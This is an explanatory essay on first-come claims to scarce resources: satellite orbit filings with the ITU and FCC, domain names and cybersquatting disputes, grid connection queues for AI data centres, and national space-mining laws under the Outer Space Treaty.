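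A satellite in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, crosses the sky in minutes, so continuous service takes a large group of them, known as a constellation. Until 2019 a government could secure the filing for a whole constellation by launching a single satellite. That year the ITU required operators in the main commercial bands to have 10% of the constellation in orbit within nine years of filing, 50% within twelve and all of it within fourteen. If an operator falls behind, the ITU reduces its filing to ten times the number of satellites in orbit at nine years, twice the number at twelve, and the actual number at fourteen. An operator that filed for 1,000 satellites and had only 60 in orbit after nine years would keep a filing for 600.

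The current rule is better than the old one, but an operator can still hold its entire claim for nine years with one satellite. The ITU has also been lenient. In 2023 it excused Rivada Space Networks from the 10% deadline, although the company had launched none of the 600 satellites it planned under filings from Liechtenstein.

### A million satellites

In September 2021 Rwanda filed with the ITU for more than 300,000 satellites in low orbit, on behalf of a company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. In December 2025 China filed with the ITU for 193,428 satellites, split equally between two constellations. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX applied to the FCC for a US licence to launch up to one million satellites, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). These would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km and run AI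 computing on solar power.

SpaceX asked the FCC to exempt it from deployment deadlines and from the bond that licensees forfeit if they miss them. It also asked to skip the processing round, in which the FCC gathers applications for the same band so that the first to file doesn't shut out the rest. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX argued that the satellites would communicate almost entirely by laser and use radio only as a backup, without any right to protection from interference, so the company would not be hoarding priority over other users.

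The FCC approved the plan in part on 25 November 2026. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the satellites must stay at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km, a much narrower range than SpaceX had requested. The FCC also postponed deciding whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites in ways other than burning them up in the atmosphere, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

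SpaceX still has deadlines, but they are generous. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists four, running from 2033 to 2040. They follow the ITU's intervals, which the FCC had adopted in July for constellations licensed outside a processing round. Under the FCC's older rule, which required half the constellation within six years, SpaceX would have needed 500,000 satellites by November 2032, but it now needs none until a year later.

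The table sets these deadlines beside those that the ITU's 2019 rule would imply for the other two filings.

| | Rwanda | China | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | more than 300,000 | 193,428 | up to 1,000,000 |
| Clock starts | September 2021 | December 2025 | November 2026 |
| First satellite | September 2028 | December 2032 | November 2033 |
| 10% | September 2030 | December 2034 | November 2035 |
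| 50% | September 2033 | December 2037 | November 2038 |
| 100% | September 2035 | December 2039 | November 2040 |

SpaceX had more than 11,000 satellites in orbit in November 2026, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). If SpaceX launched only enough to meet each deadline, it would have to launch 500,000 in the final two years, or nearly 700 a day.

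The Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, lists nine companies that want to build orbital data centres, according to Smith. Five are American and would need the FCC's approval, which only SpaceX has so far.

### Options or ordinary plans

Critics see very large filings as cheap options that pay off if the place turns out to be valuable. TechFreedom's *Assembly Line Breaks Down* (2026) makes this argument about American licensing, which it says gives operators "every incentive to file as early as possible" to gain protection from interference, even if they are far from ready to launch. The think tank says companies have exploited the system by asking for extra time. Amazon, which is building its own constellation, accused SpaceX of "speculative warehousing".

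Amazon's record gives the critics some support. The company had to launch 1,616 satellites, half of its first constellation, by 30 July 2026. In January, with 180 launched, it asked for two more years, and it had launched only 331 when the FCC ruled on the request, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Grants Amazon Flexibility on LEO Satellite Rollout* (2026). The FCC waived the deadline in June but took away Amazon's spectrum priority until March 2028, as Stan (2026) reports in *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*.

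In July the FCC made a similar penalty its general rule. A company that joins a processing round and misses the six-year deadline may keep launching, but it drops back to the round for the year in which it missed. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026) contrasts this with the old penalty, which usually limited the constellation permanently to the satellites already in orbit. The new penalty seems better suited to the problem, because a late company can finish its network while rivals who were ready sooner no longer have to work around it. Companies in a round must also post a $10 million bond, which falls as they launch. That may deter a small speculator, but it is a minor expense for anyone able to finance thousands of satellites.

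The more charitable reading is that big systems take a long time to design, so operators have to file before they know how many satellites they will need. An operator can give up satellites later without losing its place in the queue, but any it adds may go to the back. A careful engineer would therefore file for the largest system she might want. The charitable reading also fits Amazon's delay, since the company was at least building and launching satellites.

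Both readings predict huge numbers, so the size of a filing is weak evidence of the filer's intentions. Spending on factories and launches is better evidence. By that measure SpaceX is the most credible filer, though its record makes 100,000 satellites much more believable than a million. The company behind Rwanda's filing had launched three test satellites by the end of 2022. SpaceX objects that Amazon cannot call SpaceX's plan both speculative and a threat to competition, but the plan could be both, because even a constellation that may never fly can discourage others from investing in the same orbits.

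### What a full shell leaves for others

Low-orbit satellites fly in shells, thin layers at particular heights. A licence from the FCC gives no exclusive right to a shell. Blue Origin, a rocket company, asked the FCC to write this into SpaceX's licence. SpaceX called the point a truism and said it had never claimed otherwise. SpaceX also complained about Amazon, which had repeatedly asked the FCC to keep Starlink satellites at or below 580 km, beneath Amazon's lowest shell.

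SpaceX says its million satellites would take up 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km in altitude. It reached this figure by drawing a tube one kilometre wide around each orbital path and adding up the volumes. The arithmetic is right, but the figure is an average over a vast space and doesn't show how unevenly the satellites would be spread.

The sample layout in SpaceX's filing puts about half of the satellites, nearly 499,000, on 44 paths. These are sun-synchronous orbits, which keep the same angle to the Sun all year and can give a satellite almost constant sunlight. One set of 22 paths lies between 707 and 744 km up, with 11,131 satellites on each. Satellites on the same path would be 4 km apart, and neighbouring paths would be less than 2 km apart in height. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center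 constellation* (Szondy, 2026). They would move at about 7.5 km a second, so each would pass a given point roughly half a second after the one in front.

A latecomer that wanted the same sunlit path at those heights would have great difficulty fitting in. SpaceX is right that plenty of room would remain higher or lower, but the latecomer would be choosing from what was left and would have to plan its launches and manoeuvres around the satellites already in place. Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would get in the way of other companies' rockets. SpaceX answers that it has launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without serious trouble finding launch times, and that it publishes their positions so that others can avoid them. But that constellation is about a hundredth the size of the proposed one, and SpaceX both ran it and did most of the launching.

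Lasers also weaken the ITU's control over the rush for orbits. Its rules cover radio, so a constellation that communicates by laser has little need for ITU filings. A company then claims an orbit by occupying it, as a miner claimed a hole by standing in it, and the ITU's deadlines matter less than how fast the company can build and launch satellites.

Governments will next revise the radio rules at a conference in Shanghai in October and November 2027. The United States has settled its positions on 20 agenda items, according to a headline carried with SatNews' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX Starmind Constellation* (2026). The agenda includes the filing procedures and fairer access to some high-frequency satellite bands. Even if the conference fully succeeded on these items, orbital shells would still go to whoever fills them first.

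## Internet domain names

In general, the first person to ask for an internet domain name, such as example.com, gets it. Registration is cheap, and the holder can keep the name for decades without ever putting up a website, whereas a satellite operator that files for an orbit must eventually launch something to keep its place.

### How people claim a name

Computers find one another on the internet by number. The Domain Name System translates names into those numbers, which works only if each name has a single holder. The part of a name after the last dot is the top-level domain, or ending. An organisation called a registry keeps the master list of names for each ending, as the American company Verisign does for .com. Registrars sell names to the public and pass each order to the registry, which accepts the first request for a name and rejects any later one. The Internet Corporation for Assigned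 Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the system and decides which general endings to add.

In March 2026 Verisign charged registrars $10.26 a year for each .com name, according to webhosting.today (2026). Holders can keep a name without using it, as long as they keep paying for it.

These terms suit speculators. At the wholesale price, 1,000 names cost $10,260 a year, so a speculator who sells ten of them each year breaks even at an average of $1,026 per sale. The fee is the same for every .com name, so it discourages people from holding worthless names but barely affects anyone holding a good one. Short names run out first, and people have registered virtually all of the 456,976 (26⁴) possible four-letter .com names. Paper satellites tie up orbits in a similar way.

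Small fees deter speculation when each claim is worth very little. Registrars could once cancel a new name within five days for a full refund. Speculators used this to register millions of names, see which ones attracted visitors and advertising income, and return the rest. ICANN began charging for excessive cancellations in 2008, and cancellations fell by 99.7% in less than a year.

### Panavision and the man from Illinois

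Registering .com names was free until September 1995, when Network Solutions, then the registry, began charging $100 for the first two years. It did not check whether applicants had any connection with the names they wanted. That December, Dennis Toeppen of Illinois registered panavision.com and used it to show photographs of the town of Pana. Panavision, which makes film cameras, discovered this when it tried to register the name itself.

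Toeppen offered to give up panavision.com for $13,000. When Panavision refused, he registered panaflex.com, after one of its cameras, and put up a page that said only "Hello". He had also registered names matching more than 100 other trademarks, including those of Lufthansa and Eddie Bauer. Registering someone else's trademark as a domain name in the hope of profiting from it became known as cybersquatting.

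When Panavision sued, Toeppen argued that a domain name was only an address and that registering one was not a commercial use of a trademark. In April 1998 a federal appeals court ruled against him, finding that his business was selling domain names to the companies whose trademarks they contained. The court also noted that customers often guess a company's address by adding .com to its name, and might give up if that address led to Toeppen's photographs of Pana, Illinois.

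The ruling rested on a law against diluting famous trademarks, so it was less help to a small firm with a little-known brand. A lawsuit could easily cost more than the $13,000 Toeppen wanted, which gave companies a reason to pay.

However, trademark law could not fully replace the first-come, first-served rule. Delta can be a trademark for both an airline and a brand of taps, because customers are unlikely to confuse the two, but only one company can have delta.com. When several people have a legitimate interest in a name, whoever registered it first still gets it.

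### Two remedies in 1999

In 1999 ICANN adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). Everyone who registers a .com name agrees to it as a condition of the sale, so it works across borders without a treaty. A trademark owner files a complaint with an approved provider, which appoints one or three panellists to decide the case on written arguments.

The complainant must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no right to or legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder both registered it and is using it in bad faith. Offering to sell a name to the trademark's owner at a profit can show bad faith if that was the main reason for registering it. The panel can cancel the registration or transfer the name to the complainant but cannot award damages.

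The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that handles many of these cases, charges $1,500 for a case with one panellist and up to five domain names. A case usually takes about two months. WIPO received 1,857 complaints in 2000 and 6,168 in 2024, and complainants now win more than nine in ten of the cases its panels decide.

The US Congress passed the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act in November 1999. It lets a trademark owner sue anyone who registers, trades in or uses a domain name confusingly similar to the trademark with a bad-faith intent to profit. An owner who wins can claim either actual losses or a sum set by the court, from $1,000 to $100,000 per name. Someone who repeated Toeppen's scheme with 100 names would risk damages of $100,000 to $10 million. An owner who can't find the holder can sue the domain name itself, but can then win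 only the name.

Critics argue that UDRP panels favour trademark owners. The complainant chooses the provider, so a provider that wants more business has a reason to appoint sympathetic panellists. The law professor Michael Geist tested this in *Fair.com?* (2001), using more than 3,000 early decisions. Complainants won 83% of cases before a single panellist, whom the provider selects, but 60% before three panellists, whom both sides help to choose.

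Defenders of the policy reply that most cybersquatters never answer the complaint, and their cases normally go to a single panellist. A holder who asks for three panellists must pay half the fee, and is unlikely to do so without a serious defence. The gap could therefore exist even if the panels were fair. A high success rate is also weak evidence of bias, because trademark owners tend to file when they expect to win. Assigning providers at random would remove the incentive that worries critics, and would make it possible to see whether some providers' panellists are more generous to trademark owners than others.

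The policy does less to deter weak complaints. A panel can declare that a trademark owner tried to take a name in bad faith, but it can't fine the owner or award legal costs to the name's holder.

### Sunrise and landrush

When ICANN adds a domain ending, many unclaimed names become available at once. Registries usually open these endings in stages to keep cybersquatters from taking names first. In the "sunrise" period, trademark holders can register names that match their marks. A "landrush" may follow, in which anyone can apply early for a name at a higher price. If several people want the same name, the registry often auctions it. Names then go on general sale at the ordinary price, first come, first served.

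Early sunrise periods attracted fraud. When .info opened in 2001, its registry did not verify applicants' trademark claims, and people invented trademarks to get attractive words. WIPO handled about 15,000 challenges to these registrations. For the domain endings that opened from 2013, ICANN set up the Trademark Clearinghouse, a central database of verified marks.

Some registries replaced the landrush with a price that falls each day for about a week. A buyer who badly wants a name pays more to get it on the first day, while others wait for a lower price and risk losing it.

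Verisign will open .web in stages. According to Domain Brief's *web ist ab dem 6. April 2027 frei registrierbar*, verified trademark holders can register from 10 December 2026. From 12 January 2027, people who already hold a .com name can claim the same name under .web through their existing registrar, and everyone else can register from 6 April. The trademark stage is first come, first served, according to Telecompaper's *Verisign to open initial batch of .web registrations on 10 December*, so owners of identical trademarks may race each other. The .com stage also lets speculators who own good .com names claim the .web versions before the public can compete for them.

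### Digital archery

In 2012 ICANN invited organisations to apply to run their own domain endings, for a fee of $185,000 each. It received 1,930 applications for 1,409 different endings, according to IP Twins, an intellectual property firm. ICANN planned to evaluate the applications in batches of about 500, and applicants wanted to be in the first batch so they could start selling names before their rivals.

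ICANN devised "digital archery" to set the order of applications. An applicant logged in, chose a target time and tried to click at exactly that moment. The closer the click came to the target, the better the applicant's place in the queue. Fractions of a second decided the result, so network delays mattered as well as skill. Specialist firms offered to click on applicants' behalf for a fee. ICANN opened the contest in June 2012, suspended it about two weeks later after complaints about inconsistent results, and soon abandoned it.

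ICANN had avoided a random draw, partly because of California's lottery laws, but later obtained a licence to hold one. In December 2012 it drew paper tickets that applicants had bought for $100 each. Tickets for every application would have cost $193,000 in total, about the fee for one application. The draw set only the order of processing, so ICANN still had to choose between applicants for the same domain ending.

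### Getting paid to lose

ICANN encouraged rival applicants to reach their own agreements, with an ICANN auction as the last resort. Domain Name Wire (2025) reports that applicants settled most contests through private auctions, in which the losers split the winning bid. ICANN kept the money from its own auctions.

Seven applicants competed for .web. According to a 2026 account in Domain Name Wire, one of them, Nu Dot Co, secretly agreed after applications closed to bid on Verisign's behalf. Nu Dot Co insisted on an ICANN auction, although a rival had promised it at least $17 million if it lost a private one. It won in July 2016 at $135 million, the amount of the second-highest bid. If a private auction had reached the same price, the six losers could have received $22.5 million each, more than 120 times the application fee. Even a 1% chance of such a payment would have made applying worthwhile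 for an applicant with no interest in running .web.

The runner-up, Afilias, challenged the sale. In 2021 an arbitration panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws in handling the matter, according to an Afilias press release on PR Newswire. The dispute ended on confidential terms in July 2026. Nobody could register a .web name for the ten years after the auction.

### The 2026 round

ICANN accepted new applications from 30 April to 12 August 2026. Its *New gTLD Program Applicant Guidebook* set the fee at $227,000, with large discounts for applicants who qualified for support. ICANN had assumed 1,000 full-fee applications when it set the fee, but received more and now expects to return about $24,000 to each full-fee applicant, according to Guillon (2026), in *ICANN*. ICANN has kept the draw and the $100 paper tickets, and plans to announce details in early 2027.

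The rules on contested names changed the most. Each applicant could name one replacement domain ending in advance and had 14 days to switch to it after seeing what others had applied for. The replacement was void if it matched any other applicant's first choice or replacement, which kept applicants from leaving one contest by starting another.

CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* reports that 152 of the 287 applications eligible to switch did so. The number of contests fell from 262 to 226, and the share of applications involved in one fell from 54% to 44%. If each remaining contest produces one winner and every application passes evaluation, the round will add about 1,130 endings. The most contested ending is .agent, a sign of interest in AI agents, and in 2012 it was .app, according to CircleID's *From Apps to Agents*.

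ICANN also banned private settlements. Rivals for an ending may not form a joint venture, pay one another to withdraw or discuss their plans for the ending. If they break the rules, ICANN can disqualify them, keep their fees and impose financial penalties. A group that represents a recognised community can ask for priority, but otherwise ICANN auctions the ending.

An applicant who loses at auction and withdraws can now reclaim only 35% of the fee, or $79,450, and so forfeits about $148,000 before any volume refund. That removes the reason to apply in the hope of a payoff, but Domain Name Wire thinks ICANN has overcorrected and that losers should recover more of their costs. The ban also stops two serious applicants from sharing a domain ending, even if a joint venture would suit them both better than an auction.

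### Whether new endings eased the shortage

Scarcity seems to have come from more than a lack of available names. Hundreds of new endings, such as .shop and .online, gave people another chance to register words they could not get under .com. But in *From .academy to .zone* (2015), Tristan Halvorson and colleagues judged that only 15% of registrations under the new endings were for names the holder wanted to use as a main address. The rest were speculative, promotional or defensive (bought by a company to keep others from having the name). They also estimated that only half of the registries had earned enough to cover their application fees.

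These figures come from the first years, when speculators are most active, and use may have grown since. But at the end of 2024 people still held about 156 million .com names, and fewer than 40 million under all the endings from the 2012 round. The best .com names have also stayed expensive. In February 2026 the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com revealed he had bought ai.com for a reported $70 million.

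The new endings gave people more choice but not a close substitute for a good .com name. Visitors remember and trust .com, and a registry cannot create that familiarity by adding an ending. For trademark owners, each new ending is also another place where someone else might register their brand.

The domain ending .ai is the country code of Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean with about 16,000 people. It became popular even though it was not designed for artificial intelligence. The number of .ai names grew from fewer than 50,000 in 2020 to more than 850,000 in mid-2025. Registrations cost at least $140 for two years, and in 2024 they brought Anguilla's government about $39 million, or 23% of its revenue.

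Even this higher fee, about seven times the wholesale price of a .com name, has not prevented speculation. In 2023 the software entrepreneur Dharmesh Shah paid a reported $700,000 for you.ai, equal to 10,000 years of the basic fee. Once an ending becomes desirable, its best names become scarce too. A holder who resells one keeps the profit, while Anguilla continues to collect the ordinary fee.

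## Grid connections and sites for AI data centers

Requesting a grid connection has often been cheap, much like registering a domain name. But a large data center can use as much electricity as a city, and a utility may need years to build the lines and substations to supply it. Developers therefore have a reason to apply early, and to request connections at more sites than they intend to use.

### What is scarce

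AI data centers run day and night, so they need firm power, meaning electricity that is available at any hour. Many developers want new gas plants to supply it, but only a few companies make large gas turbines, and buyers can wait years for one. About 35% of the gas projects proposed for a $9 billion Texas fund had withdrawn by late 2025, partly because of turbine shortages, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, also take years to arrive.

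Connection capacity is the amount of power that can flow through a point on the grid without overloading equipment. A line may have room for one more data centre but not two. Land is plentiful in much of the United States, but few sites are beside spare grid capacity and near a gas pipeline.

### A power plant in the queue

Under the rules that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) adopted in 2003, a developer who wanted to build a 200-megawatt solar farm chose a point on the grid and sent the grid operator a request with a $10,000 deposit. She could pay another $10,000 instead of showing that she controlled the land. The date of her request set her place in the queue.

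The operator then modelled the grid with her plant and every project ahead of it to see which equipment would overload. A further study estimated the cost of the upgrades. If she accepted the cost, she signed an interconnection agreement and could build. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) calls the list of projects in these studies the "interconnection queue".

Reviewing projects one at a time can make one developer pay for grid capacity that another uses. In a hypothetical case, a line has 300 megawatts to spare, and developers A, B and C each ask to connect 200 megawatts, in that order. A fits and pays nothing for upgrades. B does not fit, so the operator charges B $50 million for work that adds another 300 megawatts. That leaves room for C, who also pays nothing.

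If A withdraws, B fits on the existing line without the upgrade, but C now exceeds the limit and would have to pay the $50 million. The operator has to study B and C again, and if C also withdraws, it must restudy every project behind C.

Developers could not know these costs in advance, so it made sense to file requests at several points on the grid, see which had the cheapest upgrades and withdraw the rest. Each extra filing cost the developer little but made the studies less reliable for everyone else.

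According to Berkeley Lab's 2026 figures, reported by the American Public Power Association, only 13% of the power plant capacity that developers asked to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025. Developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% withdrew even after signing a connection agreement. Not all the withdrawn projects were speculative, since serious projects can also lose their financing or permits. In 2025 the median project waited well over three years for an agreement.

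The queue for US grid connections held 2,061 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 two years earlier. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, enough for about 250,000 Texas homes at peak demand. S&P Global's *Five Key Takeaways from the 2026 US Interconnection Queues Analysis* (2026) counted 1,740 GW in June 2026.

### Queues for large users

Data centres and factories draw electricity from the grid, so they join a different queue from the power plants that supply it. Their operators have usually applied to the local utility, under state rules that vary widely.

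In Texas, requests from large users to connect to the grid had reached 226 GW by November 2025, nearly four times the total a year earlier. By June 2026 they exceeded 438 GW, almost 90% of it for data centres, according to ERCOT (2026), the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs most of the state's grid. By August they had risen to an estimated 474 GW (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The highest demand recorded on that grid is 85.5 GW.

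Very little of the requested capacity is running. ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW by March and observed 3.9 GW in operation, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation. Most requests are too recent for anyone to have built the projects, so the gap does not show how many will fail.

Some requests are certainly duplicates. Energy Central describes "phantom" requests from large technology companies that are comparing several sites for the same data centre. Industry guesses have run as high as five to ten requests for each data centre built. At those ratios, 474 GW of requests would mean 47 to 95 GW of demand, a range too wide to plan a grid around. Better figures are hard to get because developers often apply through subsidiaries and under confidentiality agreements.

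### First ready, first served

FERC tried to fix the generator queue with Order 2023, adopted in July 2023. Operators now study projects in clusters, and the projects in a cluster share the cost of upgrades. In the example, A, B and C would divide the $50 million. Developers must show much earlier that they control their sites, post deposits that grow as the studies proceed, and pay penalties if their late withdrawal harms other projects. Operators face fines for late studies. Earlier clusters still have priority over later ones, but a developer gains nothing by filing a day ahead of others in the same cluster.

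Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, compares regional queues before and after the order:

| Grid operator | Queue in 2023 (GW) | Queue in 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| PJM (13 states from New Jersey to Illinois) | 424 | 31 |
| California | 363 | 182 |
| Midcontinent | 241 | 271 |
| Southwest Power Pool | 131 | 172 |
| ERCOT (exempt from the order) | 245 | 421 |

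The growth of ERCOT's queue is consistent with the order having worked elsewhere, but the Midcontinent and Southwest queues also grew, and both operators are subject to the order. PJM had stopped taking new requests in 2022 while it worked through its backlog, so its queue was bound to shrink. When it reopened, 715 projects totalling more than 200 GW qualified for study. In July 2025, Congress brought forward the end of tax credits for wind and solar, which gave developers another reason to withdraw.

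The timing of withdrawals is better evidence, because a project that leaves early disrupts fewer other projects. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, studies identified unworkable projects earlier and developers abandoned them sooner.

Larger deposits hurt small developers most, because they cannot tie up as much money for years. Most of the capacity that has left the queues was solar or batteries. Other projects may also pass those already waiting. In June 2026, FERC approved a faster track in PJM for a limited number of plants that can add a lot of capacity quickly, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

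### Texas sorts its requests

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to deal with speculative requests to connect to the grid from users of 75 megawatts or more. It requires applicants to pay at least $100,000 for a study, prove that they control a site, and disclose any "substantially similar" request that might lead them to drop this one.

ERCOT also stopped studying large users one at a time, because each new project could change the results for those ahead of it. It will study the first group, Batch Zero, together and tell each project how much power it can have each year from 2028 to 2032. A project may get only part of what it asked for. Developers must then commit money by mid-2027 or give up their place.

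Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gives the first results of this sorting, as of late July:

| Preliminary status | Requests | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, keeping capacity from earlier studies | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, treatment undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible for whatever share the grid can support | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded for lack of a technical model | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

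The tests excluded almost three-fifths of the capacity before anyone had to commit much money. They also kept part of the old system of priority by date. A developer who finished a qualifying study early keeps its allocation, while one who started later must wait for another batch, even if its project is equally good.

Texas has since softened its terms. In March 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, but it dropped the fee from the rule it adopted in September, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). A 1,000-megawatt data centre would have paid $50 million. It now pays a flat $100,000 to start the study, though it must still post financial security. The use condition is also loose, since a project can fall two years behind schedule before its utility has to report the unused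 capacity to ERCOT, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026).

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking connections, and ERCOT stopped giving large ones permission to switch on. ERCOT (2026) told the commission that at least 17 data centres and cryptocurrency sites, with 6.6 GW of planned demand, had completed every step except this approval or would do so by the end of the year. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, cites a warning from the research firm BNEF that the audit could cost developers up to $15 billion. ERCOT is due to report on 10 December. The answers to its questions about similar requests could provide a firmer estimate of duplication than the industry's guesses.

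### Federal orders for large users

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large users to interstate transmission lines. Instead, on 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose changes. In *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), Willkie contrasts this with Order 2023, which prescribed standard wording for everyone, and expects the new approach to produce less litigation.

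According to Hissom, the orders apply to users of 20 megawatts or more, who will pay more of the cost of the upgrades they require. This helps households and hurts developers who had expected other customers to share that cost. The orders do not cover ERCOT or the parts of the South-east and West that have no regional operator, so a developer can still choose a site partly for its rules.

### Ready and needed in Britain

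Great Britain went further and reordered its entire grid connection queue. Requests had grown to more than 700 GW, about four times what the country needed by 2030, according to *Connections Reform Results* by the National Energy System Operator (NESO). NESO required power plants and batteries to be ready, with land and planning work in hand, and to use technology needed under the government's energy plan.

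In December 2025 NESO announced a new queue with 283 GW of generation and storage and 99 GW of demand, according to Walker Morris' *New connections delivery pipeline explained*. Battery developers lost many places in the queue, yet Knight Frank's *Connection reform update* (2025) notes that batteries still exceeded the planned range. A battery project could be ready to build and still lose its place because officials had already counted enough batteries. This system avoids a race to apply first, but it relies on the government to predict which technologies the country will need.

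Data centres had to pass only the readiness test. By June 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, was describing a sharp rise in connection requests, many of them "unlikely to progress" (*Summary of Call for Input Responses*, 2026). It has consulted on a levy on data centres to discourage speculation. The government wants to move strategically important projects ahead of others, which would apply something like the need test to electricity users. Developers with finished designs would then have the most to lose if the government did not prioritise their projects.

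### Ways round the queue

A developer who cannot get a grid connection soon enough can build a power plant on site. Enverus, an energy research company, identifies 23 Texas projects pursuing this, totalling about 12 GW. The AI company xAI used trailer-mounted gas turbines to start its Memphis data centre in 2024, before it could get enough power from the grid, and residents objected to the pollution. A site with no grid connection needs spare generators in case others break down, and its owner has to wait in line for turbines.

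ERCOT offers two compromises. A customer with its own power plant can ask for less transmission capacity. A customer that lets ERCOT cut its power use when local lines are congested can connect before grid upgrades are finished.

Some developers look for power plants that already have a grid connection. Investors plan to supply data centers from a new gas plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania, where a coal plant closed in 2023 but its transmission lines remain. In 2024, Amazon paid $650 million for a data center campus beside Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission then rejected an agreement that would have let the plant send more power directly to the campus.

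A data center that reuses the site of a closed power plant can add to the supply, but one that takes the output of a working plant leaves less for everyone else. FERC addressed the second case in December 2025 with new rules for PJM. The owner of an existing plant cannot move capacity from the grid to a data center until the upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and must pay for those upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

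SpaceX's proposed orbital data centres would avoid both the grid and the neighbours.

### Local approval

A place in the queue is of little use to a developer without local permission to build. Some developers in Batch Zero must therefore declare that they have the site approvals they need, such as permits, or that their site needs none. After Abbott's order, ERCOT also began a community impact review of planned data centres and cryptocurrency sites of 25 megawatts or more. The review includes sites too small for Batch Zero. In April, ERCOT had counted 157 of these smaller sites, with a combined demand of about 8.8 gigawatts.

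When a town might restrict data centres, developers have a reason to seek permits before the rules change, and sites that already have permission become more valuable.

### A rush or an ordinary shortage

Grid capacity can grow, unlike the number of orbital slots over the equator. A developer who loses a connection to a rival can often get one after the utility builds another line. High prices also encourage manufacturers to make more turbines. In that respect, developers compete for scarce supplies much as buyers do in any boom.

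This describes turbines better than connections. A turbine maker can raise its price until the number of buyers matches what it can build. Utilities charge for studies and equipment, but they generally do not sell spare capacity to the highest bidder, so an early applicant can get it for much less than it is worth. If BNEF's $15 billion is spread over the 49.8 GW that the audit could delay, waiting costs developers up to about $300,000 per megawatt. That is six times the fee Texas dropped and 3,000 times what a 1,000-megawatt project pays per megawatt to start a study.

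The competition for grid connections is a first-possession rush, though a more temporary one than the rush for orbits, and the rules cause much of it. An auction or a large non-refundable fee would remove most of the reason to file speculative requests, even while capacity remained scarce. Building more capacity would also make a place in the queue less valuable, but planners first need to know how much to build. ERCOT's recent forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its electricity production in six years. ERCOT itself says the forecasts are wrong because of the flood of data center requests, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026).

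## National laws on space mining

Four countries have passed laws that let companies own or trade the water and minerals they extract from the Moon and asteroids: the United States in 2015, Luxembourg in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Nobody runs the Moon or the asteroids the way ERCOT runs the Texas grid, where it can decide who connects. None of these laws gives a company the ground it mines, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to take territory in space.

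### What the treaty forbids

Article I of the treaty, as reproduced by the US Federal Aviation Administration, lets every state freely explore and use space and reach all areas of celestial bodies. Article II, the non-appropriation rule, bars states from acquiring any part of space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. Unlike a homesteader, who could gain ownership of a plot after five years on it, a country could use a lunar crater for decades without gaining title to it.

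Article II mentions only "national" appropriation, so some people have argued that individuals may still claim land. Gregory Nemitz, an American, registered a claim to the asteroid Eros in 2000. When NASA landed a probe there the next year, he sent the agency an invoice for $20 in parking fees, then sued when it refused to pay. The US courts dismissed his case.

Article VI closes most of this loophole. It makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires the state to authorise and supervise them. A government that approved a company's claim to an asteroid would have to defend that approval under Article II.

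### Owning ore without owning ground

Lawyers disagree about whether people may own the resources they mine in space, where nobody can own the ground. Supporters of mining compare space to the high seas, which no country may claim but where a crew owns the fish it lands. Luxembourg's legislators relied partly on this comparison, according to Chambers' *Luxembourg law on the exploration and use of space resources*. On this reading, Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars claims to resources still in the ground but allows claims to them once they are extracted.

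Governments have also treated lunar samples as property. The Soviet Union gave a few specks of Moon soil to the widow of its chief rocket designer, and she sold them at Sotheby's in 1993 for $442,500.

Opponents reply that the law of the sea expressly lists fishing as a freedom, while the Outer Space Treaty never mentions mining, and under its Article II "use" cannot create a title. They also see a few grams of soil as a poor precedent for an industry. Fish reproduce, but the ice in a lunar crater will not return once a company has removed it. A company that took all the ice would have everything of value in the crater without claiming the crater.

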